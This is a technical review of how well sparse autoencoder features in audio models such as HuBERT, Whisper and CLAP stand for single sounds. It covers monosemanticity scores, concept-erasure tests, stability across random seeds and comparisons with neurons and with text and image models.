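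Music needs more than one score. CLAP is a reasonable choice for instruments and genres, but researchers disagree about how much acoustic detail it captures. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) cites one system that uses CLAP to set audio effects from text prompts, which assumes that CLAP captures fine detail, and another study that argues it fails to quantify noise or echo. For loudness or pitch, the Jensen-Shannon score can be computed over classes of measured values to show whether the feature's activation follows the property. Its tolerance of different activation levels is useful here because a loudness feature should respond differently to each level of loudness. Purity is the better test for a feature that should respond to a single note or chord.

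### What happens when a score becomes a training target

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues sped up the MonoSemanticity score so that they could use it during training. Their method, MonoLoss, adds a term to the usual objective:

loss = usual loss + λ × (1 − average MS in the batch)

The constant λ sets the weight given to monosemanticity. For a dictionary trained on CLIP vectors of everyday photographs, the average score rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the variance explained fell by less than one percentage point and training took only 4% longer.

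Training rewards a higher score, so purity on ImageNet's human-made labels is better evidence of monosemanticity. Purity rose in all 12 combinations of image model and autoencoder. The largest gain, from 0.152 to 0.723, was for a model trained to classify images, where reconstruction quality also fell the most. With other models the gain was often below 0.1.

Some of the improvement comes with lower recall. The researchers also used MonoLoss when fine-tuning an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Without MonoLoss, one highly ranked unit was active on 2,837 images from several classes. With it, the unit at the same rank was active on 73 images, and all the examples shown were horses. CIFAR-10's test set alone contains 1,000 horses, so this unit misses more than 92% of them.

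Features can also stop activating. At the strongest setting for the image model SigLIP2, nearly 40% of features scored zero. The formula allows this because the average in each batch excludes features that are active on fewer than two images, so a mixed feature that stops activating no longer lowers the average. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied MonoLoss directly to a classifier's existing last layer, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They solved this by adding a new layer and applying MonoLoss to that instead.

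The choice of embedding would matter even more when training an audio model with MonoLoss than when evaluating one. If MonoLoss used CLAP, it would reward features whose clips have similar CLAP embeddings. A feature that fires on "m" across many voices and rooms would lower the average score, and training might replace it with several features for particular kinds of recording. The score would then improve while the dictionary became less useful for studying speech. The evaluation should therefore use a different embedding or, better still, phone alignments and sound tags.

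## Checking for concepts spread over many features and for unstable features

A feature that is active only on one vowel has perfect purity, and listeners may well agree with its label, but it can still be a poor account of how the model represents that vowel. Hundreds of other features might respond to the same vowel, so switching this one off changes nothing. A second dictionary trained on the same recordings might not contain the feature, or the feature might stop responding when there is background noise. Researchers can't detect these problems from purity and monosemanticity scores, because they calculate the scores for one feature in one dictionary, usually on fairly clean recordings.

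### Erasing a spoken letter

Aparin and colleagues tested how widely the last layer of HuBERT-base spreads a vowel over its dictionary. They used AVLetters2, a collection in which five speakers say the names of English letters, and concentrated on the vowels. They first ranked all 6,144 features by how well each one separates a letter such as "A" from the others, using the Fisher score. For two groups, this is usually

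F = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (σ₁² + σ₀²)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and spread of the feature's activation on "A", and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for the other letters. They then removed features from the top of the ranking and retrained a classifier after each removal. Recognition was measured on held-out recordings with a correlation that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing.

Removing 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, almost entirely erased "A". The other vowels stayed above 0.75 until more than 27% of the features (about 1,660) were removed. The dictionary therefore separates "A" from the other vowels to some extent. The paper's abstract says erasing a concept requires removing "only 19-27% of features", but 27% is the point at which the other vowels begin to degrade.

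Letter names are a slightly awkward test of vowels because the names of "A" and "I" both glide towards the vowel in the name of "E". Even a dictionary with one clean feature per phone would not separate the letters perfectly.

The figure of 19% also understates the extent of the removal. A one-second recording has 50 frames with about 50 active features each, so at most 2,500 different features can be active. The real number is probably much lower, because neighbouring frames share features. The 1,152 removed features may therefore include a large share of those that respond to these recordings.

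### Why the classifier changes the count

That result comes from a classifier without regularisation. With a standard regularised classifier, only 160 to 400 removals were needed. Both versions are logistic regression, which adds up the weighted activations to get a score s = w·f + b for each recording. The regularised version minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + ½‖w‖²

where y is 1 for recordings of "A" and −1 for the others. The first term falls as the answers improve, and the second makes large weights expensive.

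Suppose that after several hundred removals, only one remaining feature distinguishes "A", with an activation of 0.01 on "A" and zero on everything else. Raising the score for "A" by 4 would require a weight of 400, which adds 80,000 to the second term. Better answers can reduce the first term by at most 0.69 per recording compared with guessing. The regularised classifier therefore makes almost no use of the feature, and "A" appears to be gone, even though an unregularised classifier could still use the feature to detect it.

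The count also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger, the same trace would need a tenth of the weight and a hundredth of the penalty, so more features would have to be removed before "A" disappeared. With regularisation, Aparin and colleagues needed fewer removals from the dictionary than from HuBERT's original activations. Unless both were on the same scale, this comparison may be weak evidence of which one keeps vowels more separate.

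The unregularised classifier has a different weakness. The researchers acknowledge that it had more features than training recordings, so it converged poorly and gave unstable results. They divided the recordings 5:2 between training and testing, which suggests seven recordings of each letter per speaker. That would leave 25 training recordings of "A" and ten test recordings. With thousands of features and so few examples, a classifier can fit even random training labels perfectly. It may then fail on the test recordings even though real traces of "A" remain.

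If a classifier can still recognise "A" in new recordings after 400 removals, the information must still be there, regardless of the regularised version's result. Failure after 1,152 removals is less informative, because the information may have gone or the classifier may have been too unstable to find it. The safer conclusion is that "A" survives the removal of several hundred of the features that best identify it.

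Fisher scores for 6,144 features, calculated from a few dozen recordings, will rank many features near the top by chance. Removing those features has no effect, but they still add to the count of 1,152, so it would be wrong to conclude that this many features represent "A".

### Recognising a concept and erasing it

Aparin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with no features and adding them from the top of the ranking (top-k probing). One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy.

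The two results are compatible. If 300 features each respond reliably to "A", any one of them is enough to recognise it, but all 300 must be removed to erase "A" from the model's representation. A labeller who finds one of these features has found a good detector for "A" but only a small part of how the model represents it.

One or two coordinates of HuBERT's original activations worked about as well, so the result is not evidence that the sparse autoencoder isolated the vowels.

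Other properties of speech show a similar gap. About 10 to 150 features captured most of the information about a speaker's gender or whether a recording was noisy. For five accents and five emotions, the number was 500 to 3,000. Removing the information completely took about 2,000 features. Aparin and colleagues point out that an accent depends on several cues, including phones and intonation, so we shouldn't expect a single feature to represent it. These tests are more reliable than the one with letters because the researchers trained the classifiers on reconstructed model vectors of 768 numbers and had 1,500 recordings for each accent.

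One experiment used Whisper's features to predict when the model would treat a recording without speech as if it contained some. With 100 features, a classifier did about as well as with all 6,144 on two of three datasets and slightly worse on the third. On WHAM, a dataset of background noise, a single feature reached an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.82 for all the features. But Whisper makes this error on about half of the WHAM recordings, so always predicting an error would score about 0.68. The single feature's score is therefore weak evidence that the concept is concentrated in one feature.

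*Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, compared seven audio encoders and found that they differ greatly in how many features hold most of the evidence for a label. In CLAP-HTSAT, a version of CLAP, the number is about eight. That model learned from descriptions that name sounds, so its training rewarded it for separating the things that labels name. Speech encoders spread the evidence more widely, which is less surprising given that HuBERT, for example, learned without any labels.

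A count such as eight also depends on whether it covers the features needed to recognise a sound or those needed to remove it. In HuBERT, one or two features are enough to recognise a vowel, but removing it takes hundreds. Batra and colleagues presented their work at ICML's *Learning to Listen* (2026), a workshop for extended abstracts of up to four pages. Their figure is best used to compare encoders, not to estimate how many features must be removed to erase a sound.

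### Match rates between training runs

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random values, and a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. To see which features survive such a change, Aparin and colleagues ran the same recordings through two dictionaries and compared the frames on which features were active. For features a and b, the overlap is

overlap = (frames where both are active) / (frames where at least one is active)

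A feature has a match if its overlap with any feature in the other dictionary exceeds 0.5. For example, two features that are each active on 300 frames must have more than 200 frames in common to match. The match rate is the fraction of features that have a match.

Unrelated features are unlikely to score above 0.5 on this measure by chance. If two such features are each active on a share p of the frames, their expected overlap is about p / (2 − p), which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above two thirds. Very few features in these dictionaries are active that often.

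The table shows the match rates as percentages of all 6,144 features. The last two rows compare a dictionary halfway through training with the same dictionary at the end.

| Dictionaries | Recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two seeds | Speech | 7 | 29 | 48 | 70 | 52 |
| HuBERT, two seeds | Sound events | 7 | 23 | 37 | 44 | 30 |
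| HuBERT, two seeds | Music | 6 | 25 | 41 | 55 | 37 |
| HuBERT, halfway and end | Speech | 25 | 41 | 59 | 82 | 71 |
| Whisper, halfway and end | Speech | 21 | 32 | 26 | 61 | 76 |

The abstract says "over 50% of the features remain consistent across random seeds". This is true in only three of the 15 comparisons between seeds: layers 10 and 12 on speech, and layer 10 on music. In layer 1, more than 90% of features had no match.

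The claim also has no support for Whisper, because the paper compares Whisper's dictionaries only with earlier versions of themselves, which is an easier test than comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds. At layer 12 of HuBERT, the match rate on speech was 71% within one run but 52% between seeds, and at layer 1 it fell from 25% to 7%. Whisper's within-run rate of 76% at layer 12 therefore probably overstates how many of its features would reappear with a new seed.

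Some of the low rates may be less worrying than they look, because the 6,144 features include any that are never active in the test recordings and so can't have a match. Aparin and colleagues report that the number of working features was at least twice the width of the model, so there could be as few as 1,536. If layer 1 had only 1,536, its 419 matches on speech would be 27% of its working features, compared with 7% of all 6,144. The speech sample also had about ten times as many frames as the others, so more features had a chance to be active in it. Dividing by the number of features active in each sample would make the rows easier to compare.

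Near-copies within a dictionary can raise the rate, because several features may match the same feature in the other dictionary. This matters most for Whisper, where 13% of first-layer features had a near-copy on speech and 22% on music, compared with less than 1% in HuBERT's first layer. A pair of near-copies is also the simplest case of a concept that one feature doesn't fully account for.

HuBERT and Whisper have almost no features in common by this measure. At layer 12, 3% of features matched on speech and fewer than 1% on sound events or music. Yet features with phone labels covered about 90% of speech frames correctly in both models. The two dictionaries seem to hold similar information about phones but divide it among their features differently. Small differences in timing could also lower the overlap.

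### Why features fail to return

The most detailed evidence on instability comes from language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They matched features by direction instead of by activity, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in no more than 5%.

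The unstable features were individually unpredictable, but together they occupied nearly the same region of the model's activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries cover the same region but divide it up differently each time. They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well.

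This could connect the two problems in audio. If the recordings of a vowel fill a small region that many features share, erasing the vowel will require removing many features, and dictionaries trained with different seeds may divide the region differently. A test would compare the regions that two HuBERT dictionaries use for "A", as well as the individual features. If the regions agree, the finding that 300 features together represent the vowel could be reproducible even where a label for any one of them is not.

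In GPT-2, removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features. A feature for a rare sound, such as a sneeze, might therefore be more likely to disappear than one for a common phone.

The share of unstable features also depends on the training method. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased it from 5% to 12%. The batch version of the top-k rule, which AudioSAE uses, was as unstable as the ordinary version. The older design with a penalty on activations had under 1% unstable features, but explained less of the variance at a similar sparsity.

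A feature can have a good label and still not reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features got labels that predicted their activity well, but few reappeared with a new seed. An untrained HuBERT would be a useful control for audio labels, since even random filters respond to differences in loudness or pitch.

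Two seeds are enough to estimate an average match rate, but not to establish that a particular feature is stable. A feature that appears in half of all runs has a 50% chance of matching in one comparison, a 12.5% chance of matching in all of three and a 0.1% chance of matching in all of ten. Anyone relying on a single laughter feature should therefore train several more dictionaries. The extra runs can also be used to build a new dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several dictionaries, removed near-copies, kept the features that returned most often and used them as the starting point for a brief training run. The resulting dictionary reconstructed the model's vectors almost as well as an ordinary one.

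### Good reconstruction with different features

The share of variance a dictionary explains in the model's vectors is a poor guide to whether it has found the right features, though researchers often judge dictionaries by it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on artificial data in which the dictionary explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

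In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined how the reproducibility of features depends on the amount of training data. For each of three language models, they compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They paired features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A feature counted as reproduced only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B.

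| Training tokens | Reproduced, batch top-k | Reproduced, older design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have a dictionary that worked well but shared few features with the reference.

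Under the easier criterion, that both methods choose the same partner, the match rate was 67% at 5 million tokens with batch top-k. The two features in such a pair can still mean different things. In one example with moderate similarity, the smaller dictionary's feature responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three published examples, the partners have the same feature number, which suggests the runs started from the same random values. If so, dictionaries with different seeds would probably agree even less.

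The audio studies used very different amounts of data. Aparin and colleagues trained each dictionary on 500 million frames, the same number as the reference here, but neighbouring frames of sound are so similar that the data is less varied than one would expect from its size. Parra's dictionary for HuBERT used about 760,000 frames, and the dictionaries for TitaNet used about 1.1 million vectors. Those dictionaries are smaller and may need less data, but their features need to be checked with a second seed before anyone treats them as facts about the model. Ghosh and colleagues recommend such checks whenever individual features are being studied.

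Batra and colleagues found a similar separation in audio using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the next layer's vector instead of rebuilding their input. Their transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, yet in Whisper-S none of the connections between layers was specific to one class of sound. Across the pairs of layers they examined, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity was only 0.123, which means that explained variance accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in monosemanticity.

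Part of the explanation may be that consecutive layers are very similar. Each transformer block adds its output to the running sum, so a transcoder can predict most of the next vector by copying the current one, without any features that stand for single sounds. The correlation is for transcoders and could be different for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

### Features that stop responding in noise

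The same study tested the effect of corrupting the recordings. In Whisper-S, the overall vectors kept nearly the same direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped activating, which caused the largest drop in classification scores in the study. A researcher who checked only vector similarity would have concluded that Whisper-S was robust.

A small dictionary shows how both can happen. Suppose a feature for "m" has direction (1, 0), a feature for a dog's bark has direction (0.6, 0.8), and only one feature can be active at a time. A clean frame at (2, 0.9) gives 2 for "m" and 1.92 for the bark, so the "m" feature is active. If noise moves the frame to (2, 1.1), the bark rises to 2.08 and the "m" feature drops from 2 to zero, although the cosine similarity between the two frames is 0.997. With 50 active features instead of one, the weakest of them are at the same risk,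 because noise can raise other features above them.

A labeller can measure each feature's stability by running the same clips with and without added noise. The frames line up exactly, so the overlap formula for two dictionaries also works for one feature in two conditions. People should listen to the noisy clips as well. If they can no longer hear a laugh, it is correct for a laughter feature to stop responding. If the feature stops responding while the laugh is still obvious, its label holds only for recordings with little noise.

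## How audio features compare with neurons and with language and vision features

Training a sparse autoencoder and naming its features is worth the effort only if the features each stand for a single thing more often than the model's own neurons do. There is little evidence on this for audio models, and much of it comes from the smallest version of Whisper.

### Neurons in Whisper tiny

Ellena Reid made an early attempt to label Whisper's neurons in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023). Reid ran 10,000 two-second clips through Whisper tiny and listened to the ones that activated each neuron most strongly, with the volume turned up around the moment of peak activity. The resulting table covers 50 of the 1,536 neurons in the feed-forward part of block 2, the third of four encoder blocks. Reid labelled 37 of them with speech sounds, two as "noise" and one as the sound of a microphone turning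 on, and left ten unlabelled. Most labels name a single sound, but some are broader, such as "b/d", "A/E/I" and "vowels". Three neurons share the label "w". In a comment on the post on the online forum LessWrong, Reid reports finding no recognisable sounds in the first two blocks.

Labels based on the strongest examples can be too narrow, as Reid found here. At lower activations, neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to both "c" and "g". Sadov repeated the test on neuron 1 and was less worried by the result, because all of its sounds resemble "j". A weaker activation might mean only that a "j" is less certain. Neuron 3's sounds are also similar, since "g" is a voiced version of a hard "c". Both neurons are polysemantic relative to a list of phones, but perhaps not relative to a list of articulations. One could test Sadov's reading by synthesising sounds that change gradually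 from "sh" to "j" and checking whether the activation rises steadily.

Sadov's stronger objection concerns negative values. Neuron 0 has both its most positive and most negative values on "m". Neuron 1's positive peaks often have negative values just before and after them, which Sadov takes as evidence that the neuron doesn't encode its sound in a simple linear way.

The activation function may explain much of this. The values come from GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero. In between, at about x = −0.75, the output reaches its lowest possible value of −0.17. Suppose the input to neuron 0 rises during an "m" and then falls again:

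| | Before | Start of "m" | Middle | End of "m" | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to GELU | −3 | −0.75 | 2 | −0.75 | −3 |
| Output | −0.004 | −0.17 | 1.95 | −0.17 | −0.004 |

GELU's output is most negative at the edges of the "m", even though its input is higher there than in the surrounding speech. The negative values Sadov found beside neuron 1's peaks lie between −0.17 and −0.15, near GELU's minimum. Neuron 0 may therefore respond only to "m". Looking at the input to GELU instead of the output would show whether it does.

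Sadov's first dictionary was for the residual stream of the same block, so some of its features can be set beside Reid's neurons:

| Sound | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| "m" | 0 | 85 |
| "ch" and "sh" | 1 (also "j") | 101 |
| "th" | 22 and 45 | 30 |
| "i" | 5 and 39 | 166 |

The sparse autoencoder didn't separate "ch" from "sh" any better than the neuron did. But it had only 200 features for vectors of 384 numbers, so this was a weak test of sparse autoencoders.

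### Preferred axes and AR&D's comparison

Faisal and colleagues report a much larger difference in AR&D, where the highest monosemanticity score was 1.14 for Qwen2-Audio's raw activations and 9.33 for sparse features. However, the raw activations are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes.

Let x be the vector in the residual stream and W the matrix with which the next layer reads it. For any rotation R,

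(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

so rotating the vector and adjusting the matrix leaves the result unchanged. Feed-forward neurons do have preferred axes, because rotating a vector before GELU does not give the same result as rotating it afterwards. Sadov notes that the residual stream sometimes has preferred axes anyway, because common training algorithms adjust each coordinate by its own statistics. This is a side effect, though, and gives no reason to expect that a coordinate will match a concept.

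AR&D's comparison is therefore fair as a test of features against more or less arbitrary directions, but it says little about neurons.

The score can also favour sparse features over residual coordinates, because it compares each unit's top clips with its bottom clips. A sparse feature's bottom four clips are chosen arbitrarily and have little in common. A residual coordinate also takes negative values, so its bottom four are the most negative clips and may well resemble one another. Suppose the top clips have an average similarity of 0.6 for both units, and the spread is always 0.05. If the bottom clips average 0.2 for the feature and 0.5 for the coordinate, the feature scores 8 and the coordinate only 2, although their top clips are equally coherent. AR&D's results may reflect this bias, since features with randomly chosen top clips reached 2.13, well above the best raw coordinate.

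Faisal and colleagues also tried steering, in which they fixed one unit at a chosen value and checked whether the model's answer changed. Steering with features linked to happiness changed the answer from "neutral" to "happy" in 75% of samples, compared with 13% for raw coordinates. In three other tests, steering worked in 47 to 68% of samples with features and 4 to 9% with coordinates. These gaps are large enough to matter for controlling the model. But the same objection about axes applies, and the labels for raw coordinates were so poor that many of the chosen coordinates may have been unrelated to emotion or gender.

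### The 2026 case for neurons

Language model researchers have recently become more optimistic about interpreting neurons. Cammarata revisits an early image model, InceptionV1, known for a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were with later improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data. For language models, Cammarata argues that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Whisper's neurons have almost no negative activity, so in practice each has one pole.

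Other work supports parts of this argument. A feed-forward neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In Part 1 of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steered models about as well as trained methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a model computes its output.

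It is less clear whether these results apply to models as small as most audio encoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, present neurons as sparse units that people can describe concisely and whose activity they can predict. When they kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen parts of one large model, its prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. A pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models while allowing the same rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest 21.5%. The smallest of the 23 models has 270 million parameters, while Whisper tiny has 39 million. If the trend extends to audio, Whisper tiny may need an even larger share of its neurons at each frame. That would make it harder to explain a frame by listing a few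 neurons, though it wouldn't make the neurons polysemantic.

### An equivalent test for audio neurons

Tigges and colleagues provide a useful template. They test descriptions by detection, by simulation (predicting how strongly a neuron responds) and by input synthesis (creating new inputs from the description), with random directions as a baseline. A version for Whisper should use neurons inside the feed-forward layers and record their values before and after GELU. It should also train a sparse autoencoder on the same feed-forward vectors, with as many features as neurons. Otherwise any difference between neurons and features could come from the choice of layer or the size of the dictionary.

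Forced alignment would make it possible to measure each unit's purity and recall at several activation levels, which matters because Reid's neurons looked purer at high activations than at lower ones. Speech inputs are also easy to synthesise. For example, if neuron 3 is labelled "c", a speech synthesiser can produce "ka" and "ga" in the same voice for comparison.

The test should also cover what each unit does to the output. In a language model, researchers can compare the vector that a neuron adds with the model's vectors for words. Whisper's encoder has no vocabulary, so they would have to change a unit and see how the transcript changes. Sadov did this with feature 30, the "th" feature. Turning it down removed "th" from several places in the transcript of one recording. Doing the same with neurons 22 and 45, which Reid also labelled "th", would directly compare features with neurons.

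### Duplicates and matches across layers

Aparin and colleagues compare their dictionaries with Gemma Scope, Google's collection of sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2. They count near-copies within a dictionary and features with a match in a later layer, using the overlap measure from their random-seed tests. The table shows their counts converted to percentages of 6,144 features for HuBERT and Whisper and 16,384 for Gemma. The audio figures are for speech recordings. The five columns are layers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 12 of the audio models and layers 2, 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma. Matches are between each layer and the one in the next column.

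| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies, HuBERT | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Near-copies, Whisper | 13 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Near-copies, Gemma | 29 | 48 | 19 | 43 | 17 |
| Matches, HuBERT | 1.5 | 4 | 7 | 24 | – |
| Matches, Whisper | 15 | 21 | 10 | 44 | – |
| Matches, Gemma | 21 | 20 | 20 | 18 | – |

Aparin and colleagues conclude that their dictionaries are less redundant than Gemma's and have similar overlap between late layers. The numbers fit the first conclusion, but the difference in redundancy may not be mainly due to audio.

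Gemma's share of near-copies jumps between 17% and 48% from one layer to the next, which suggests that something other than the model's redundancy is changing. It could be sparsity, because Gemma Scope offers dictionaries with different numbers of active features, and Aparin and colleagues don't specify which ones they used. Sample size may also play a part. The speech sample had 749,450 frames, so an average feature was active on about 6,100 of them, but the paper doesn't specify which text was used for Gemma or how much. In a short text, many rare features would be active on only one or two tokens, and any two features active only on the same single token would count as perfect copies.

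Matches rise to 24% in HuBERT and 44% in Whisper for the last pair of layers compared in each model. Part of this increase probably comes from the smaller gap between the layers, since nearby layers hold similar vectors. These pairs are two layers apart, while the other audio pairs are three apart and Gemma's are four or six apart.

### Removing a concept from audio and from text

Aparin and colleagues also write that erasing a speech concept takes hundreds to thousands of features, while tens are enough to remove gender or occupation from a language model. They cite a 2024 paper by Farrell, Lau and Conmy for the language model figure, but that paper is about making language models unlearn knowledge, so it is an odd source for a claim about gender and occupation.

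More importantly, the two kinds of test may measure different things. In the vowel experiment, the researchers trained a new classifier after each removal, so a vowel counted as erased only when a new classifier could no longer recognise it. Tests on language models often check whether the model's own answers change. Suppose 300 features each add 1 to the evidence for "A", and a model answers "A" only while the total is above 270. Removing 30 features changes its answer, but a newly trained classifier could still recognise "A" from the other 270 and might fail only after nearly all 300 were removed. The same dictionary would therefore need tens of removals in one test and hundreds in the other.

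Fereidouni and colleagues judged concept removal in language models by the model's own answers. They suppressed units linked to one concept and measured the drop in accuracy on that concept, minus the average drop on other concepts. They also measured how much this harmed the model's general ability to predict text. When they set the chosen units to zero, as Aparin and colleagues did, sparse features did better than the model's hidden-state coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the target concept, features did better in 38 of 40. Even within text, the advantage of features over coordinates depended on how the concept was removed.

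Audio models also need fewer changes when the test measures their behaviour. In another AudioSAE experiment, adjusting 100 of Whisper's features reduced the share of non-speech recordings that it treated as speech from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the adjustment almost eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. Sadov changed several words in a transcript with a single feature, but the dictionary had only 200 features, which left less room to divide a sound among many. Neither experiment erased a concept completely, but both make it doubtful that audio needs many times more removals than text.

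Some speech concepts may still be more spread out. An accent, for example, affects vowels, consonants and rhythm. But a writing style also affects many parts of a text, so a fair comparison would need concepts of similar breadth.

### The comparison with vision

Pach and colleagues report a gap similar to AR&D's between features and raw coordinates in the image model CLIP. The best raw coordinate scored 0.01 in every layer they tested. With a batch top-k dictionary no wider than the layer, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. In another type of dictionary of the same width, about 90% of features scored higher than the raw coordinates. Sparse training therefore raises the scores even without adding units.

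These raw units are also mostly residual-stream coordinates, so the agreement with AR&D comes partly from using the same weak baseline. The score also heavily favours sparse units, because weak responses to many images lower it. Suppose koalas make up 1% of the images, and pairs of koala images have a similarity of 0.8 while all other pairs have a similarity of zero. A sparse feature that is fully active on koalas and inactive on everything else scores 0.8. A coordinate with a value of 1 on koalas, 0 on a few images and 0.5 on all the others scores about 0.0003, because the images at 0.5 make up most of the total weight. Both units rank koalas highest, so a person looking at the top 16 images couldn't tell them apart.

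The low score is correct in one sense, since the coordinate responds to nearly everything. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from finding better directions and how much from setting small values to zero. A simple control would be to keep only the 20 largest coordinates of each CLIP vector, the number Pach and colleagues allow in their dictionaries, and recalculate the score.

Making the dictionary wider seems to help more in vision than in audio. In CLIP, the highest score for a batch top-k feature rose from at most 0.73 at the layer's own width to 1.00 at 64 times that width. In AR&D, widening the dictionary from 4 to 16 times the layer's width raised the highest score by less than 8%. But the two studies tested different ranges of width and used scores with different scales, and both results depend on a single best feature.

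### What a matched comparison would look like

Some of these differences could reflect the nature of sound, while others have more ordinary explanations.

| Reported difference | What audio itself might contribute | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predict speech features less well than text features | Sounds overlap, and one token is too short to understand by ear | The labeller handles text better; the dictionary reconstructs speech less well |
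| Fewer near-copies than in Gemma Scope | No obvious reason | Sample size, sparsity, choice of dictionary |
| More removals needed than in text | Some speech concepts have many separate cues | Retrained classifiers in one test, the model's own answers in the other |
| Less gain from wider dictionaries than in vision | Unclear | Different scores and ranges of width |

The first difference has the best evidence because the CosyVoice3 study used the same labeller to test speech and text features from one dictionary. The other three comparisons vary too many things at once to isolate the effect of sound.

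A matched comparison with language could use audiobooks, which exist as both sound and text. HuBERT-base and BERT-base would make a good pair because both have 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, and both learned by filling in hidden parts of their input. Researchers could train dictionaries on the same layers of each model, with the same number of features, the same k and several random seeds. A spoken word lasts for many frames but takes up only one or two text tokens, so they would take each feature's peak activation over the word, giving both dictionaries one value per feature for each word.

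The concepts should be ones both models could represent, such as a particular word or part of speech. Measuring each feature's purity and recall against labels for these concepts would replace the names written by a captioning model, so the results would no longer depend on how well that model recognises sounds. Removal tests should train a new classifier on the same number of examples for each model, and separately check whether the model's own predictions change. Comparisons with feed-forward neurons and random directions would show how much the sparse autoencoder adds in each model.

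For vision, labelled video could serve the same purpose as the audiobooks. In a clip of a barking dog, the same label applies to the picture and the sound, so researchers could calculate purity and recall for features in an image model and an audio model on the same events. They would have to leave out clips where the dog is heard but not seen, or the image features would be marked as missing dogs that aren't in the picture.
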